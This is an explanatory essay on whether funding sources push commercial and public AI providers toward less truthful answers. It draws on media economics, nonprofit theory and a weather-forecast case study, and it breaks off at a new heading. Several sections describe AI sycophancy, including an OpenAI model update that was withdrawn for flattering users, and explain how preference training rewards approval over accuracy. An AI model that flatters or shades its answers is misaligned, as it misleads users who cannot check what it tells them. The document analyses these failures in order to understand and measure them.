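# Do commercial and public AI providers face different pressures on truthfulness?

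## Who pays for AI systems and what truthfulness means

An AI provider is an organisation that builds an AI system or offers one to users. The best-known systems are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to respond to questions and instructions. Companies supply most of the widely used systems. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and Anthropic makes Claude, and both sell access to individuals and businesses. Governments, universities and charities can also supply AI systems, and some governments have already paid for their own models. People ask these systems about medicine, law, money and politics, often because they do not know the answer themselves, which makes it hard for them to notice a bad one. Commercial and public providers get their income from different people. Judging whether the resulting incentives affect their answers requires a clear definition of a truthful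 answer.

### Four ways an answer can fail

Truthfulness means saying what the evidence supports, with the confidence it supports, and not misleading by omission. Researchers who study language models often use the word more narrowly. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety tests for these models, treats it as factual accuracy. The wider definition is more useful here because an answer can be accurate in every sentence and still leave the reader with a wrong belief.

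The simplest failure of truthfulness is a false statement, such as telling a user that a medicine first went on sale in 1987 when the right year is 1994. A false statement that an AI system presents as fact is called a hallucination, though usage varies. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) applies the word to output that is nonsensical or unfaithful to a source the model was given. Under that definition, a summary that added a true fact missing from the original document could count as a hallucination.

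An answer shows false confidence when it claims more than the evidence supports, even if it turns out to be right. For example, a system would show false confidence if it told a patient that an operation will relieve their back pain when trials show that it does so in about six patients out of ten.

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or sound advice. For example, a system might tell a user that their business plan is ready for investors even though the plan loses money on every sale.

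Omission is the hardest of the four to catch because every sentence in the answer can be true. For example, someone asks how to borrow money for a car, and the system describes two loans correctly but leaves out a cheaper one that appeared in the same search results, so the borrower overpays.

None of these failures requires an intention to deceive, because truthfulness, as defined above, depends on how the answer relates to the evidence and not on motive. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* follows earlier work in using the word "lie" only when the speaker knows the correct answer. Philosophers and engineers disagree about whether a language model knows anything in that sense, but the borrower with the expensive loan is misled either way.

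Sycophancy needs a more careful definition, because adapting to a user is often right. Explaining inflation more simply to a child is helpful, but changing the account of its causes to suit the user's politics is sycophantic. OpenAI's published rules for its models draw roughly the same line. As quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), they require the factual content of an answer to an objective question to stay the same however the user phrases it, and they tell the model not to change its position merely to agree with the user. A simple test would be to ask the same question twice, with opposite opinions attached, and compare the facts in the two replies.

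Researchers test for sycophancy in several ways, which do not all measure the same thing. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) sorted these tests into five approaches in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*. In one, researchers give the model a description of the user and check whether its answers shift to fit it. In another, they wait for a correct answer, ask "Are you sure?" and count how often the model abandons it. The first approach can mistake ordinary personalisation for sycophancy, and the second does not distinguish sycophancy from instability. None of the reviewed studies measured how people perceive the behaviour. Sycophancy scores from different studies are therefore not directly comparable, which makes it harder to rank providers.

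### Calibration

False confidence has a better-established measure called calibration, which is the match between stated confidence and outcomes. Suppose a system marks 200 of its answers "80% sure". It is well calibrated at that level if 160 of them are right, and overconfident if only 120 (60%) are.

Good calibration does not require much knowledge. If half the correct answers to a set of yes-or-no questions are "yes", a system that gives every question a 50% chance of "yes" is perfectly calibrated but gives the user no information. A useful system must also be informative.

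Calibration can also be checked only by collecting many answers and counting how many were right. A user who gets a single answer marked "80% sure" and finds that it is wrong cannot tell whether it was one of the expected misses or a sign of habitual overconfidence.

### How ratings shape the answers

A user's wishes can reach a model's answers through its training. A language model first learns from a large body of text, and at that stage it can produce many different replies to the same question, good and bad. Developers then commonly use preference training, which teaches the model to produce answers that people, or models imitating people, rate highly. It has three steps:

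1. The model generates two or more answers to the same question.
2. People, or models trained to imitate people's judgements, rate the answers.
3. The developer's software adjusts the model so that answers like the higher-rated ones become more likely.

The developer repeats these three steps over a great many questions. No step involves checking an answer against the facts, so accuracy is rewarded only to the extent that raters recognise it and choose to reward it. If a rater who believes that antibiotics cure colds prefers a reply that fluently agrees to one that corrects the mistake, the adjustment makes agreement more likely next time. Batzner and colleagues write that in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known version of the method, models learn to optimise for human approval, which need not mean truthful or helpful answers. Georgetown Law's brief cites research in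 which convincingly written sycophantic replies beat correct ones in a non-negligible share of comparisons.

The ratings can also come directly from customers. OpenAI trained an update to its GPT-4o model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users. It withdrew the update in April 2025, after four days, because the model had become too flattering.

Preference training can also make a model more accurate, provided raters have the time, expertise and reference books to mark errors down. Government laboratories have reason to use the method too, and can do so as easily as companies. Money affects the process earlier, when somebody decides whose ratings count and how heavily to weigh them against other goals.

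### Who can withdraw the money

Whoever pays for an AI system has influence because they can stop paying. Whether that influence favours accurate answers depends partly on how well they can judge the system's accuracy.

| Source of money | Who can withdraw it | What that party sees of the system's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer subscriptions | The subscriber, by cancelling | Their own conversations, often on subjects they cannot check |
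| Business contracts | The customer firm | Results on its own tasks, and any trials it runs of rival systems |
| Advertising | The advertiser, and indirectly users who leave | Clicks and sales, but little of the answers themselves |
| Investment | Shareholders and funds, by selling or by refusing new money | Revenue, growth, published test scores and news of conspicuous errors |
| Government grants and budgets | A legislature, ministry or funding agency | Official reports, audits, complaints and press coverage |
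| Donations | Foundations and individual donors | The provider's own reports, plus any evaluation the donor commissions |

Only the subscriber reliably both pays for the answers and reads them. In a business, a manager may sign the contract while other employees use the system. An advertiser pays for answers that other people read. A dissatisfied user of a free public service has no payment to cancel, so they have to complain, vote or stop using it. The ministry may learn of the problem late or not at all.

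Even the two largest specialist AI companies have quite different mixes of income. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 50% more than in the previous quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) that consumers and businesses each supply about half of the company's revenue, and that more than 100 million users pay.

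Advertising is still a small part of OpenAI's revenue. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) puts ChatGPT's annualised advertising run rate at $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after a spike on Cyber Monday. This measure projects a short period's revenue over twelve months, so a busy shopping week can inflate it. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that the whole company's run rate was roughly $50 billion at the end of November. On those numbers, advertising brings in about 4% to 6% of the total.

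Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). This total is not directly comparable to OpenAI's because Anthropic counts sales made through its cloud partners, as 凤凰网 explains, while OpenAI counts only its own share of the income from some partnerships.

Large business customers matter a great deal to Anthropic. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the twelve months to September 2026, and about 250 brought in more than $10 million. In 2025, two customers each supplied 12% of revenue. Many of the other large customers had no long-term contract and could cut their spending at any time, according to 程 (2026) in *Anthropic招股书，全招了*.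 If a customer that supplies 12% of revenue cancelled over a wrong answer, Anthropic would notice the loss, whereas a single subscriber cancelling would make no visible difference.

Large customers may use that power for something other than accuracy. The head of one business told Axios, in *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), that the risk of companies switching to cheaper models was "existential". A firm that finds a cheaper model good enough may knowingly accept a few more errors. Quality does seem to matter, since Forlini relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that partly blamed the stall in OpenAI's revenue on the poor reception of its GPT-6.2 model. But the complaints came from early testers who disliked the model, one of whom recommended a rival for programming, and users' dislike of a model may not mean that it misinforms them. A sycophantic model, for example,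 can please users while misinforming them.

Investors also put pressure on AI companies, especially those that spend more than they earn. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, according to 凤凰网. That was more than its revenue, so it needs new capital as well as customers. Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public in November 2026, while OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). Investors can test a chatbot themselves, but the figures they see every quarter are financial. Poor accuracy will affect those figures mainly if it reduces sales or leads to lawsuits.

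### Commercial, public-mandate and nonprofit providers

A commercial provider gets its money from sales, subscriptions, advertising or investors who expect a profit. A public-mandate provider gets all or most of its money from public funds and has a stated public duty. A nonprofit provider may earn revenue but may not distribute profit to owners.

Real organisations mix these features, because ownership, funding and mandate can vary separately. A public body that sells advertising alongside its government grant has advertisers to keep. A nonprofit that charges for subscriptions can lose subscribers just as a company can. A private company whose contract with a health ministry sets a minimum accuracy for its answers has a public duty while the contract runs. An outside firm can also have several kinds of influence over a provider at once. 程 points out that some of Anthropic's investors are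 also its suppliers, sales channels and competitors.

Anthropic is a commercial provider under the definition above, since it depends on sales and investment, but it also has a formal public purpose. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares, describes it as a public benefit corporation. Such a company must weigh its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. The purpose is broad and does not mention accurate answers, so a board could pursue it in good faith while giving accuracy more or less priority.

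### What a fair comparison would hold equal

The question is whether the source of funding changes truthfulness when capability and the ease of checking answers are held equal. Otherwise, differences in either could be mistaken for effects of funding.

A model's capability depends heavily on spending. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure, according to Rijo. A public model built on a small fraction of that might make more false statements because it is weaker, and those errors would not be evidence of pressure from ministers. Similarly, a company's model may give more correct answers because the prospect of profit helped fund its computing, even if the company is no more willing to tell customers what they would rather not hear.

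Users can punish only the errors they find, so it matters how easily they can check an answer. A programmer often learns within minutes that code does not run, but someone who asks which pension to choose may not discover a bad answer for twenty years. If companies mostly sold programming tools and public bodies mostly gave pension advice, the difference in subject matter alone could explain a gap in their error rates.

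The clearest test would ask the same questions of two equally capable systems whose providers differed only in who could withdraw their funding. It would also have to score all four failures, because a provider can reduce one by increasing another. For example, a system that refuses every difficult question makes few false statements but omits much that its users need to know.

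## How a payer's wishes can change what an information provider says

Most of the theory about funding and truthfulness comes from economists who study newspapers and television. They distinguish demand-driven distortions, which please the audience, from funder-driven distortions, which please whoever pays or appoints the provider. When subscriptions fund a newspaper, its audience and its funders are the same people, but a minister, an advertiser or a donor may want something the audience does not.

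### Readers who like to be agreed with

Economists traditionally expected competition to make news more accurate. Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, showed that whether it does depends on what readers want. In their model, a newspaper receives some data, such as the latest unemployment figure, and prints it with whatever slant it chooses. Readers who want only information would have to work to undo any slant, so if all readers are like this, no newspaper slants its reports, not even a monopoly. Competition then only lowers the price.

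The result changes if readers also dislike news that contradicts their beliefs. With slightly simplified symbols, such a reader's satisfaction with the newspaper is

U = u − c·s² − k·(n − b)² − P

Here u is the basic value of reading a newspaper, s is the slant, n is the news as printed, b is what the reader believes and P is the price. The number c measures how much the reader dislikes slant, and k how much they dislike contradiction. If d is the data, the slant that pleases this reader most is

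s = k/(c + k) × (b − d)

The newspaper therefore moves its report part of the way from the data towards the reader's belief. If the reader dislikes slant and contradiction equally, the newspaper moves its report halfway. For example, if the data show the economy at −6 on some scale and readers believe it is at +2, the newspaper will report −2.

An information provider can slant a report toward a payer's wishes without saying anything false. Mullainathan and Shleifer imagine two reports of a rise in unemployment from 6.1% to 6.3%. One has a headline about recession fears and omits the earlier rate. The other announces a turnaround and gives the rise of 0.2 percentage points but not the rate itself. Each quotes a respectable expert who agrees with its headline.

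Suppose now that all readers share the same belief. A monopoly newspaper gives them the slant they like best and charges as much as they will pay. When a rival enters, the price falls sharply, but both newspapers keep the slant the monopoly chose, because these readers would find straight reporting less pleasant. Adding more competitors changes neither the price nor the slant.

If readers' beliefs are spread evenly from −1 to +1, a monopoly newspaper slants towards the middle, but two competing newspapers slant towards −1.5 and +1.5, beyond even their most extreme readers. Newspapers with similar slants have to cut prices to win the readers between them, so each gains by moving away from the other. Someone who reads only one of them gets a more distorted account than the monopoly would have given, but someone who reads both can recover the facts, because each prints what the other leaves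 out. Mullainathan and Shleifer conclude that differences among readers do more for accuracy than competition does, at least for people who read widely.

That remedy may not work for chatbots. A newspaper prints the same edition for all its readers, but a chatbot can adapt its answer to each user's beliefs. Two rival chatbots could then slant their answers the same way for the same person, who would learn little by comparing them.

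Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found evidence of this catering when they compared the political phrases in American newspapers with the politics of the areas the papers served, according to Marginal Revolution's *Is "media bias" just good business?* (2006). But lopsided coverage does not always mean that an outlet is distorting the news. *What is Newsworthy?* (Armona, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) studied American network television news from 1968 to 2013. The networks covered bad unemployment news more than good, and American military casualties in Iraq more than those in Afghanistan. Both imbalances shrank greatly once the researchers accounted for how surprising each event was, given what viewers had reason to expect. The paper also describes a case in which the most useful reports are the most profitable, because viewers visit more often when reports are more useful and advertisers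 pay by the size of the audience. So dependence on an audience distorts the news only when the audience rewards something other than useful information.

### Readers who want the truth but cannot check it

*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) argues that even readers who care only about the truth can lead a source to report less truthfully. Readers cannot directly see how good a source is, so they judge it partly by whether its reports sound plausible. A report that contradicts what they firmly believe looks like a mistake, so a source that wants a reputation for quality has a reason not to print it.

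Suppose a reader thinks there is a 70% chance that a new bridge will open on time, and that the local newspaper is equally likely to be excellent (always right) or mediocre (right three times in four). The reader would expect an excellent newspaper to report "on time" with 70% probability and a mediocre one with 60%, because a mediocre newspaper sometimes predicts a delay wrongly and sometimes misses one. If the reader assumes the newspaper reports what it finds, "on time" raises their estimate that it is excellent from 50% to 54%, while "late" lowers it to 43%. A mediocre newspaper whose reporters have found signs of a delay can therefore protect its reputation by suppressing them.

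The effect weakens if readers soon learn the truth. Once the opening date has passed, a correct report raises the reader's estimate of the chance that the newspaper is a good one to 57%, and a wrong report lowers it to zero, whatever the reader expected beforehand. Based on its reporters' evidence, the mediocre newspaper has a 56% chance of being right if it prints "late" and a 44% chance if it prints "on time", so its best choice is now to report what it found.

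Competition can help in this model because a rival may publish the facts that show who was right. It helps less when readers want confirmation, since they may not welcome the correction. The two theories also imply different reactions when AI users learn that a flattering answer they rated highly was wrong. Users who enjoyed the flattery might still rate it highly, while those who mistook it for a good answer would change their rating.

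### Governments and advertisers

Governments can also pay news outlets to withhold information. *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?* (Besley and Prat, 2006) models outlets that may find proof that the government is bad, and a government that can offer each of them money or favours to suppress it. Outlets in the model cannot invent stories, so they can distort the news only by leaving things out.

The price of silence is higher than it first appears. If every other outlet has agreed to keep quiet, the one that refuses will have the story to itself and attract the whole audience. The government must therefore offer each outlet as much as it would earn from an exclusive, even though it would earn far less if everyone published. The government will buy up the media only if

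number of outlets × cost of silencing one outlet < value of staying in office

Suppose staying in office is worth $110 million to the ruling party and an exclusive is worth $10 million to a newspaper. Laws against bribery make the party spend $2 to deliver a favour worth $1, so silencing each newspaper costs $20 million. The party can afford to silence at most five.

Governments can do favours for media owners without bribing them. Besley and Prat point out that until 2003 the Fiat group controlled two of Italy's top three national newspapers, and that a carmaker can gain from import restrictions, subsidies for new cars and road building. Governments can also reward friendly outlets with interviews. In Peru under Alberto Fujimori, the head of the intelligence service bribed media owners directly. His records show that he paid them about a hundred times as much as judges and politicians, which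 suggests that he feared the owners more.

Ownership affects how easily a government can deliver such favours. Besley and Prat expect state-owned media to be the easiest to influence, unless their governance makes them independent. They give the BBC as an example of this independence. They expect private media companies with many small shareholders to be the hardest to influence. Media companies that also own other businesses fall in between, because the government can help those businesses.

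Data from 88 countries fit this account. Where the state owned a large part of the newspaper market, national leaders had been in office for 12.4 years on average, compared with 5.2 years elsewhere, and corruption was worse. Besley and Prat warn against reading this as cause and effect. Leaders who stay in power longer also have more time to take over newspapers.

In Besley and Prat's model, commercial revenue protects an outlet because a government must pay more to silence one that earns more from its audience. Having many outlets also helps, though they acknowledge that additional outlets can increase bias when readers want their views confirmed. Subscription income can therefore make a newspaper more willing to criticise ministers but less willing to contradict its readers.

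Advertisers are a different kind of outside payer. Ellman and Germano, economists who have studied advertisers' influence on the press, quote Patrick Le Lay, then president of the French television channel TF1, as saying, "What we are selling to Coca-Cola is human brain time." A soft-drinks company that buys this time wants viewers to be relaxed and attentive. It has little reason to care whether the evening news is accurate, unless errors drive viewers away or accurate reporting embarrasses the company.

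### Why a ban on distributing profit might help

If a provider profits from misleading people, one remedy is to stop anyone from keeping the profit. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann developed this idea in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), starting from contract failure, which occurs when buyers cannot judge what they are getting well enough to hold the seller to a promise. A nonprofit's managers gain less by cutting corners because nobody can keep its surplus.

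*Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) turns the argument into a model. A founder chooses the quality of a service after customers have paid for it, and no court can verify what they received. Lower quality saves money but hurts the founder in other ways, such as through a damaged reputation or a bad conscience. The owner of an ordinary company can take the savings home, while the head of a nonprofit can spend them only on perks such as a nicer office or longer holidays, which are worth less to them than cash.

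For instance, suppose a nursery could save $100,000 by hiring less competent staff, but the damage to the founder's reputation and conscience would be as bad as losing $60,000. The founder of a for-profit nursery would come out $40,000 ahead. The founder of a nonprofit would have to take the savings as perks. If $100,000 of perks were worth only $40,000 to them, they would end up $20,000 worse off, so they would keep the better staff. Parents who understand this may pay more for the nonprofit, so even a selfish founder might choose that status.

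Glaeser and Shleifer cite earlier research which found that for-profit nursing homes used more sedatives, a cheap way to keep patients calm. Their example from the business of supplying information is the Gemological Institute of America, a nonprofit that certifies the quality of diamonds. They presume that it is a nonprofit partly to reassure buyers that sellers cannot easily corrupt it. Customers would have no reason to trust a nonprofit more if its founders could collect customers' money and then convert the organisation into a company that paid the surplus to the founders.

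Scholars dispute how far this applies to ordinary customers. Hansmann himself, replying to a critic, wrote that contract failure is much weaker for the services nonprofits typically sell than for those they fund from donations. A donor who pays for famine relief abroad never sees the food arrive, whereas a parent visits the nursery every day. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* goes further and applies the idea only to donors. An AI system sold by subscription is harder to classify, because the customer receives every answer but often cannot judge it.

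Weak incentives also have drawbacks. *Agents Without Principals* argues that an organisation without shareholders can become inefficient or spend its customers' money on activities they would not have chosen to support. This waste might cost customers more than an owner's profit would have. The same article notes that a ban on distributing profit cannot help anyone choose between two nonprofits.

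*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), the newest criticism, concludes in the American Business Law Journal that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy. It also calls the theory's central comparison, of what nonprofit and for-profit managers personally gain from cheating, a methodological mistake. There is good reason to be wary of that comparison, because a nonprofit manager may gain less from cheating but also have less to lose, so the temptation could be just as strong.

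### A simple model of shading

The following model is an illustration that combines parts of these theories. Shading, written s, is the distance between what a provider says and what the evidence supports. Here it is measured in percentage points of overstated confidence. The provider chooses s to maximise

a·s − q·R·s²/2

- **a** is the payer's taste for the shaded answer, meaning how much the provider gains from each extra point of shading.
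- **q** is the chance that somebody detects the shading.
- **R** sets the size of the loss if they do.

Squaring s penalizes large distortions disproportionately, on the assumption that people forgive a slight exaggeration more readily than a gross one. Mullainathan and Shleifer's results also depend on a penalty that rises with the square of the slant, which they note could come from damage to the provider's reputation.

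Each further point of shading brings in a and adds q·R·s to the expected loss. The provider stops where the two are equal, so its best choice is

s = a/(qR)

If a = 9 and R = 10, a provider with a 0.9 chance of detection shades by 9/(0.9 × 10) = 1 point, and one with a 0.05 chance shades by 9/(0.05 × 10) = 18 points. An adviser whose evidence supports 60% confidence would claim 61% in the first case and 78% in the second. The adviser's greed and the client's wishes are the same in both cases, but shading is 18 times as large in the second because detection is 18 times less likely.

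Under public funding, *a* represents the preferences of whoever sets the budget or appoints the director, rather than those of customers or investors. That person may have no view on how to treat a sprained ankle, in which case *a* is close to zero and the public body has little reason to slant its advice. But the same person may care a great deal about whether the government's housing policy has worked, and on that subject *a* could be as large for the public body as for any company.

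Public funding can also raise or lower R. A statutory duty and a strict auditor would raise it, while a guaranteed budget would lower it because dissatisfied users could not take their money elsewhere. The invented figures below illustrate these differences.

| Provider and subject | a | q | R | Shading (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company, errors easy to detect | 9 | 0.9 | 10 | 1 |
| Company, errors hard to detect | 9 | 0.05 | 10 | 18 |
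| Public body, subject of little interest to ministers | 1 | 0.05 | 10 | 2 |
| Public body, subject ministers care about, weak penalties | 9 | 0.05 | 5 | 36 |

On these numbers the public body is far more truthful than the company about medicine and half as truthful about the government's record, even though errors are equally hard to detect. An average over all subjects could hide both differences, and a test covering only one of these subjects would miss one of them.

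Nonprofit status lowers a, because managers who cannot take profits home value extra revenue less. But if the penalty for shading, R, is also lost revenue, they will care less about that too. If they value each dollar of revenue at 40 cents, a and R both fall by 60% and s does not change. Glaeser and Shleifer avoid this result because the penalty for low quality in their model is not monetary. A ban on distributing profits should therefore do the most good where managers fear disgrace, or dislike misleading people, more than they fear losing sales.

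The model speaks of a provider choosing s, but preference training can shade an AI model's answers without anyone deciding that it should.

Each letter in the formula gives a question to ask about an industry:

1. Whose approval brings in money?
2. How soon do errors show?
3. Who can punish them?

Timing matters for the second question because discovering an error late often has the same effect as never discovering it. Anyone can check a forecast of rain within a day, but an error in a thirty-year forecast may surface after the people responsible have retired. The third question is separate because people can notice an error and still be unable to do anything about it. A buyer can address both questions by tying pay to measured results.

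### What the model leaves out

The formula's most obvious omission is professional norms. As q approaches zero, it implies unlimited shading, yet many doctors, statisticians and reporters tell the truth when nobody could catch them lying. A simple fix is to add a personal penalty for dishonesty, m, that applies whether or not anyone finds out. The best choice becomes s = a/(qR + m). With m = 1 and the company's figures from before, shading rises from 0.9 points when errors are easy to detect to 6 points when they are hard to detect. This increase is less than sevenfold, compared with 18-fold without the norm. Norms reduce shading most where outside checks are weakest, and they may differ between two organisations with identical funding.

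The model also leaves out competence, and an incompetent provider can be badly wrong even when s is zero. An outsider may not be able to tell an honest mistake from a convenient one. Collecting many errors can help, by showing whether they tend to favor answers that earn the provider money. Even a consistent pattern would not prove that money caused it, because incompetence may also skew errors in one direction.

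Finally, the model assumes that the provider already knows what the evidence supports. Finding out costs money, and funding affects how much a provider will spend. In an extension of Besley and Prat's model, each outlet chooses how much to invest in investigation. Outlets invest more when audience revenue is higher, because a good story is worth more to them.

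## Weather forecasts from public and commercial services

Governments and companies both publish weather forecasts, often for the same town on the same day, and anyone can soon check them against the actual weather. In the United States, the National Weather Service is a government agency that publishes its forecasts for free. The Weather Channel is a commercial cable network and website that reached more than 87 million American households in the mid-2000s. Researchers who compare the two can hold at least one factor equal, because a wrong rain forecast is equally easy to detect from either source.

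### How to score a forecast

Researchers score many rain forecasts together because one day's weather is not enough to tell whether a 20% chance of rain was right. They usually use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, with rain counted as 1 and no rain as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 20% scores 0.2² = 0.04 on a dry day and 0.8² = 0.64 on a wet one.

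Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Suppose the true chance of rain is p and the forecaster reports f. The expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The forecaster cannot change p(1 − p), which reflects how unpredictable the day is. The other term, (f − p)², is a penalty that is zero only when the forecast f equals the true chance p. If the true chance is 5%, an honest forecast has an expected score of 0.0475. Reporting 20% instead raises it to 0.070.

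The squaring is essential because a forecaster scored on the plain gap between forecast and outcome would get the best expected score by reporting a 0% chance of rain when they believed it was 5%.

Brier scores from different places are hard to compare, because a forecaster in a desert can score well by predicting no rain every day. Researchers therefore often convert them into skill scores, which measure the improvement over a baseline forecast that gives the local average chance of rain every day. A skill score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the baseline, and a negative score is worse.

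### The Weather Channel's extra rain

The Weather Channel's forecasts were heavily biased when they gave a low chance of rain. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, compared 169,163 of its rain forecasts for 42 places, from November 2004 to January 2006, with records from nearby weather stations. When the channel gave a near-term chance between 40% and 90%, it rained about as often as forecast. But when it gave a same-day chance of 20%, its most common same-day forecast, it rained only 5.5% of the time.

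Viewers would have struggled to notice that the forecasts overstated the chance of rain, because few people keep count. Suppose someone sees ten forecasts of 20% for independent days, and all ten days stay dry. This would happen about 11% of the time if the true chance of rain was 20%, and about 57% of the time if it was 5.5%. Ten dry days are therefore a reason to suspect the forecasts.

The best-known explanation is that the channel exaggerated the chance of rain on purpose, to suit its viewers. The statistician Nate Silver popularised it in 2012, in an article for The New York Times Magazine and in his book *The Signal and the Noise*. *tut tut tut looks like rain* (Sharp, 2012) quotes his argument that people do not mind when a forecast of rain turns into a nice day, but curse the forecaster when unexpected rain ruins a picnic. Silver quotes Bruce Rose, a former vice president of the channel,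 who said that if its forecasts had no bias, "we'd probably be in trouble". In a longer extract in *the weatherman is not a moron* (Curry, 2012), Silver blames private forecasters for catering to viewers at the risk of accuracy.

Bickel and Kim suggest a more mundane cause, the channel's forecasting procedure. A footnote in the conference version of their paper credits their description of the procedure to correspondence with the same Bruce Rose in December 2007. The channel's forecasters did not adjust the chance of rain directly. They changed the description of the day, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and software then made the smallest change to the underlying numbers that would fit the new description. Because the software treated a day as dry up to a 29% chance of rain, it seems to have handled all chances below that level as nearly equivalent, so a forecast could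 stay at 20% when the evidence supported 5%.

The channel overstated the same-day chance of rain by 8.6 percentage points on average from April to September, but by only 2.9 points from October to March. This difference fits Silver's story about picnics, but it also fits the editing-tool explanation, since forecasters presumably have the most reason to write "isolated thunder" in summer.

Later data favour the tool as the explanation. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) checked almost 13 million forecasts of the probability of precipitation at 734 stations between November 2008 and October 2010. In the warm months, the channel's next-day forecasts overstated the chance of rain by 0.6 percentage points, down from 6.4 in the earlier study. Viewers presumably disliked unexpected rain just as much in 2010, so a constant preference for pessimistic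 forecasts does not explain the change. The evidence is imperfect, because the later study left out same-day forecasts, an average can hide errors that cancel out, and the overstatement in the cold months grew from 1.4 points to 3.2.

Evidence from other companies points the other way. Eric Floehr, who co-wrote the later study, runs a business that checks forecasts. According to ForecastWatch's *Best Sellers* (2019), he found that AccuWeather, a rival of the channel, also predicted rain too often, while the Weather Service was more accurate. A quirk in one company's software cannot explain a bias at another. Silver's book, in a passage that a reader posted on Econlib, adds that the bias grew as forecasts moved further from the government's original data and closer to consumers.

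Both explanations may be partly right. The tool can explain how the extra rain got into the forecasts without anyone choosing to add it, and Rose's remark suggests why the company did not rush to remove it.

The channel also avoided giving a 50% chance of rain. Bickel and colleagues report that it did so intentionally, because it believed users would take 50% as an admission of ignorance. In the earlier study, its forecasts for eight days ahead included 4,082 of 60% and only 95 of 50%. But a 50% forecast is informative in the United States, where rain fell in about 22% of the daytime periods studied. If the true chance is 50%, rounding to 60% adds 0.01 to the expected Brier score, a measure of forecast error. The loss of accuracy is small, but the company chose to give users a less accurate number because it expected them to prefer it.

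### Comparing the two services

Bickel and colleagues also scored the Weather Service and a third provider, CustomWeather, which sells forecasts to other businesses. The public Weather Service beat the Weather Channel in both seasons and at every forecast range they compared.

| Skill score (higher is better) | National Weather Service | The Weather Channel | CustomWeather |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–March, 1 day ahead | 0.469 | 0.420 | 0.438 |
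| October–March, 2 days ahead | 0.409 | 0.369 | 0.405 |
| October–March, 3 days ahead | 0.329 | 0.269 | 0.345 |
| April–September, 1 day ahead | 0.358 | 0.330 | 0.312 |
| April–September, 2 days ahead | 0.295 | 0.278 | 0.295 |
| April–September, 3 days ahead | 0.223 | 0.199 | 0.255 |

The providers' rain forecasts covered different periods. CustomWeather's covered a full 24 hours and the other two providers' covered 12, so its scores are only roughly comparable with theirs. The Weather Channel's 12 hours ran from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. local time everywhere. The Weather Service's period matched that on the East Coast in winter but ran from 4 a.m. to 4 p.m. on the Pacific coast. The researchers collected all the forecasts at the same time, so in the West the Weather Channel was forecasting 16 hours ahead and the Weather Service 13.

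These differences probably do not explain the channel's lower scores. In the Northeast, where the periods matched, the Weather Service's skill scores were still 11% to 25% higher in the cold months and 1% to 23% higher in the warm ones. The channel scored higher in only three of the 54 combinations of region, season and forecast range, and two of those were in the West, where it was at the greatest disadvantage. Its choice of hours may even have served people in the West better, since more of them care about rain at 6 p.m. than at 5 a.m.

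A lower skill score does not prove that a forecaster is less honest, however. The score depends mostly on how well the forecaster separates wet days from dry ones, which is a matter of knowledge and equipment. Poor calibration usually affects the score much less. In the 2004–2006 data, the channel's inflated 20% forecasts added only about 0.006 to a same-day Brier score of 0.095. Correcting them would have raised its skill score from 0.36 to about 0.40. Detecting shading requires checking calibration at each level of probability, because the overall score can obscure it.

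That check shows that the Weather Service also made errors, giving too low a chance of rain on average. Three days ahead in the warm months, its forecasts averaged 15.8%, while rain fell 21.9% of the time. Part of the gap comes from how the service displayed low chances. It did not show 0% and usually did not show 10% either, and the researchers counted each blank as 0% because they thought most users would do the same. Its mid-range forecasts were also too low, and the researchers suggest raising them by about five percentage points. Nothing in the study indicates that any official wanted drier forecasts, but a user who saw no number and left the umbrella at home was still misled by the omission.

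CustomWeather also predicted too little rain at every forecast range. Its warm-season forecasts for the next day were too low by 6.4 points, the largest average error in the study. Not all commercial forecasters, therefore, overpredict rain. CustomWeather's customers were businesses, which may care less about pleasant surprises. However, its founder's comments to the researchers suggest that technical problems also affected its forecasts.

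Overconfidence in long-range forecasts was a more consistent commercial failing. The Weather Channel published chances of rain up to nine days ahead and CustomWeather up to fourteen. The Weather Channel's forecasts were less accurate than the local average from the eighth day, and CustomWeather's from the seventh. The Weather Service often did not publish a chance of rain even four days ahead. CustomWeather's founder admitted that its method for the later days "obviously needs improvement". Customers may well prefer a ten-day forecast to a four-day one, which would give companies a reason to publish longer forecasts, but neither company gave that as its motive.

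### A newspaper and its baseball team

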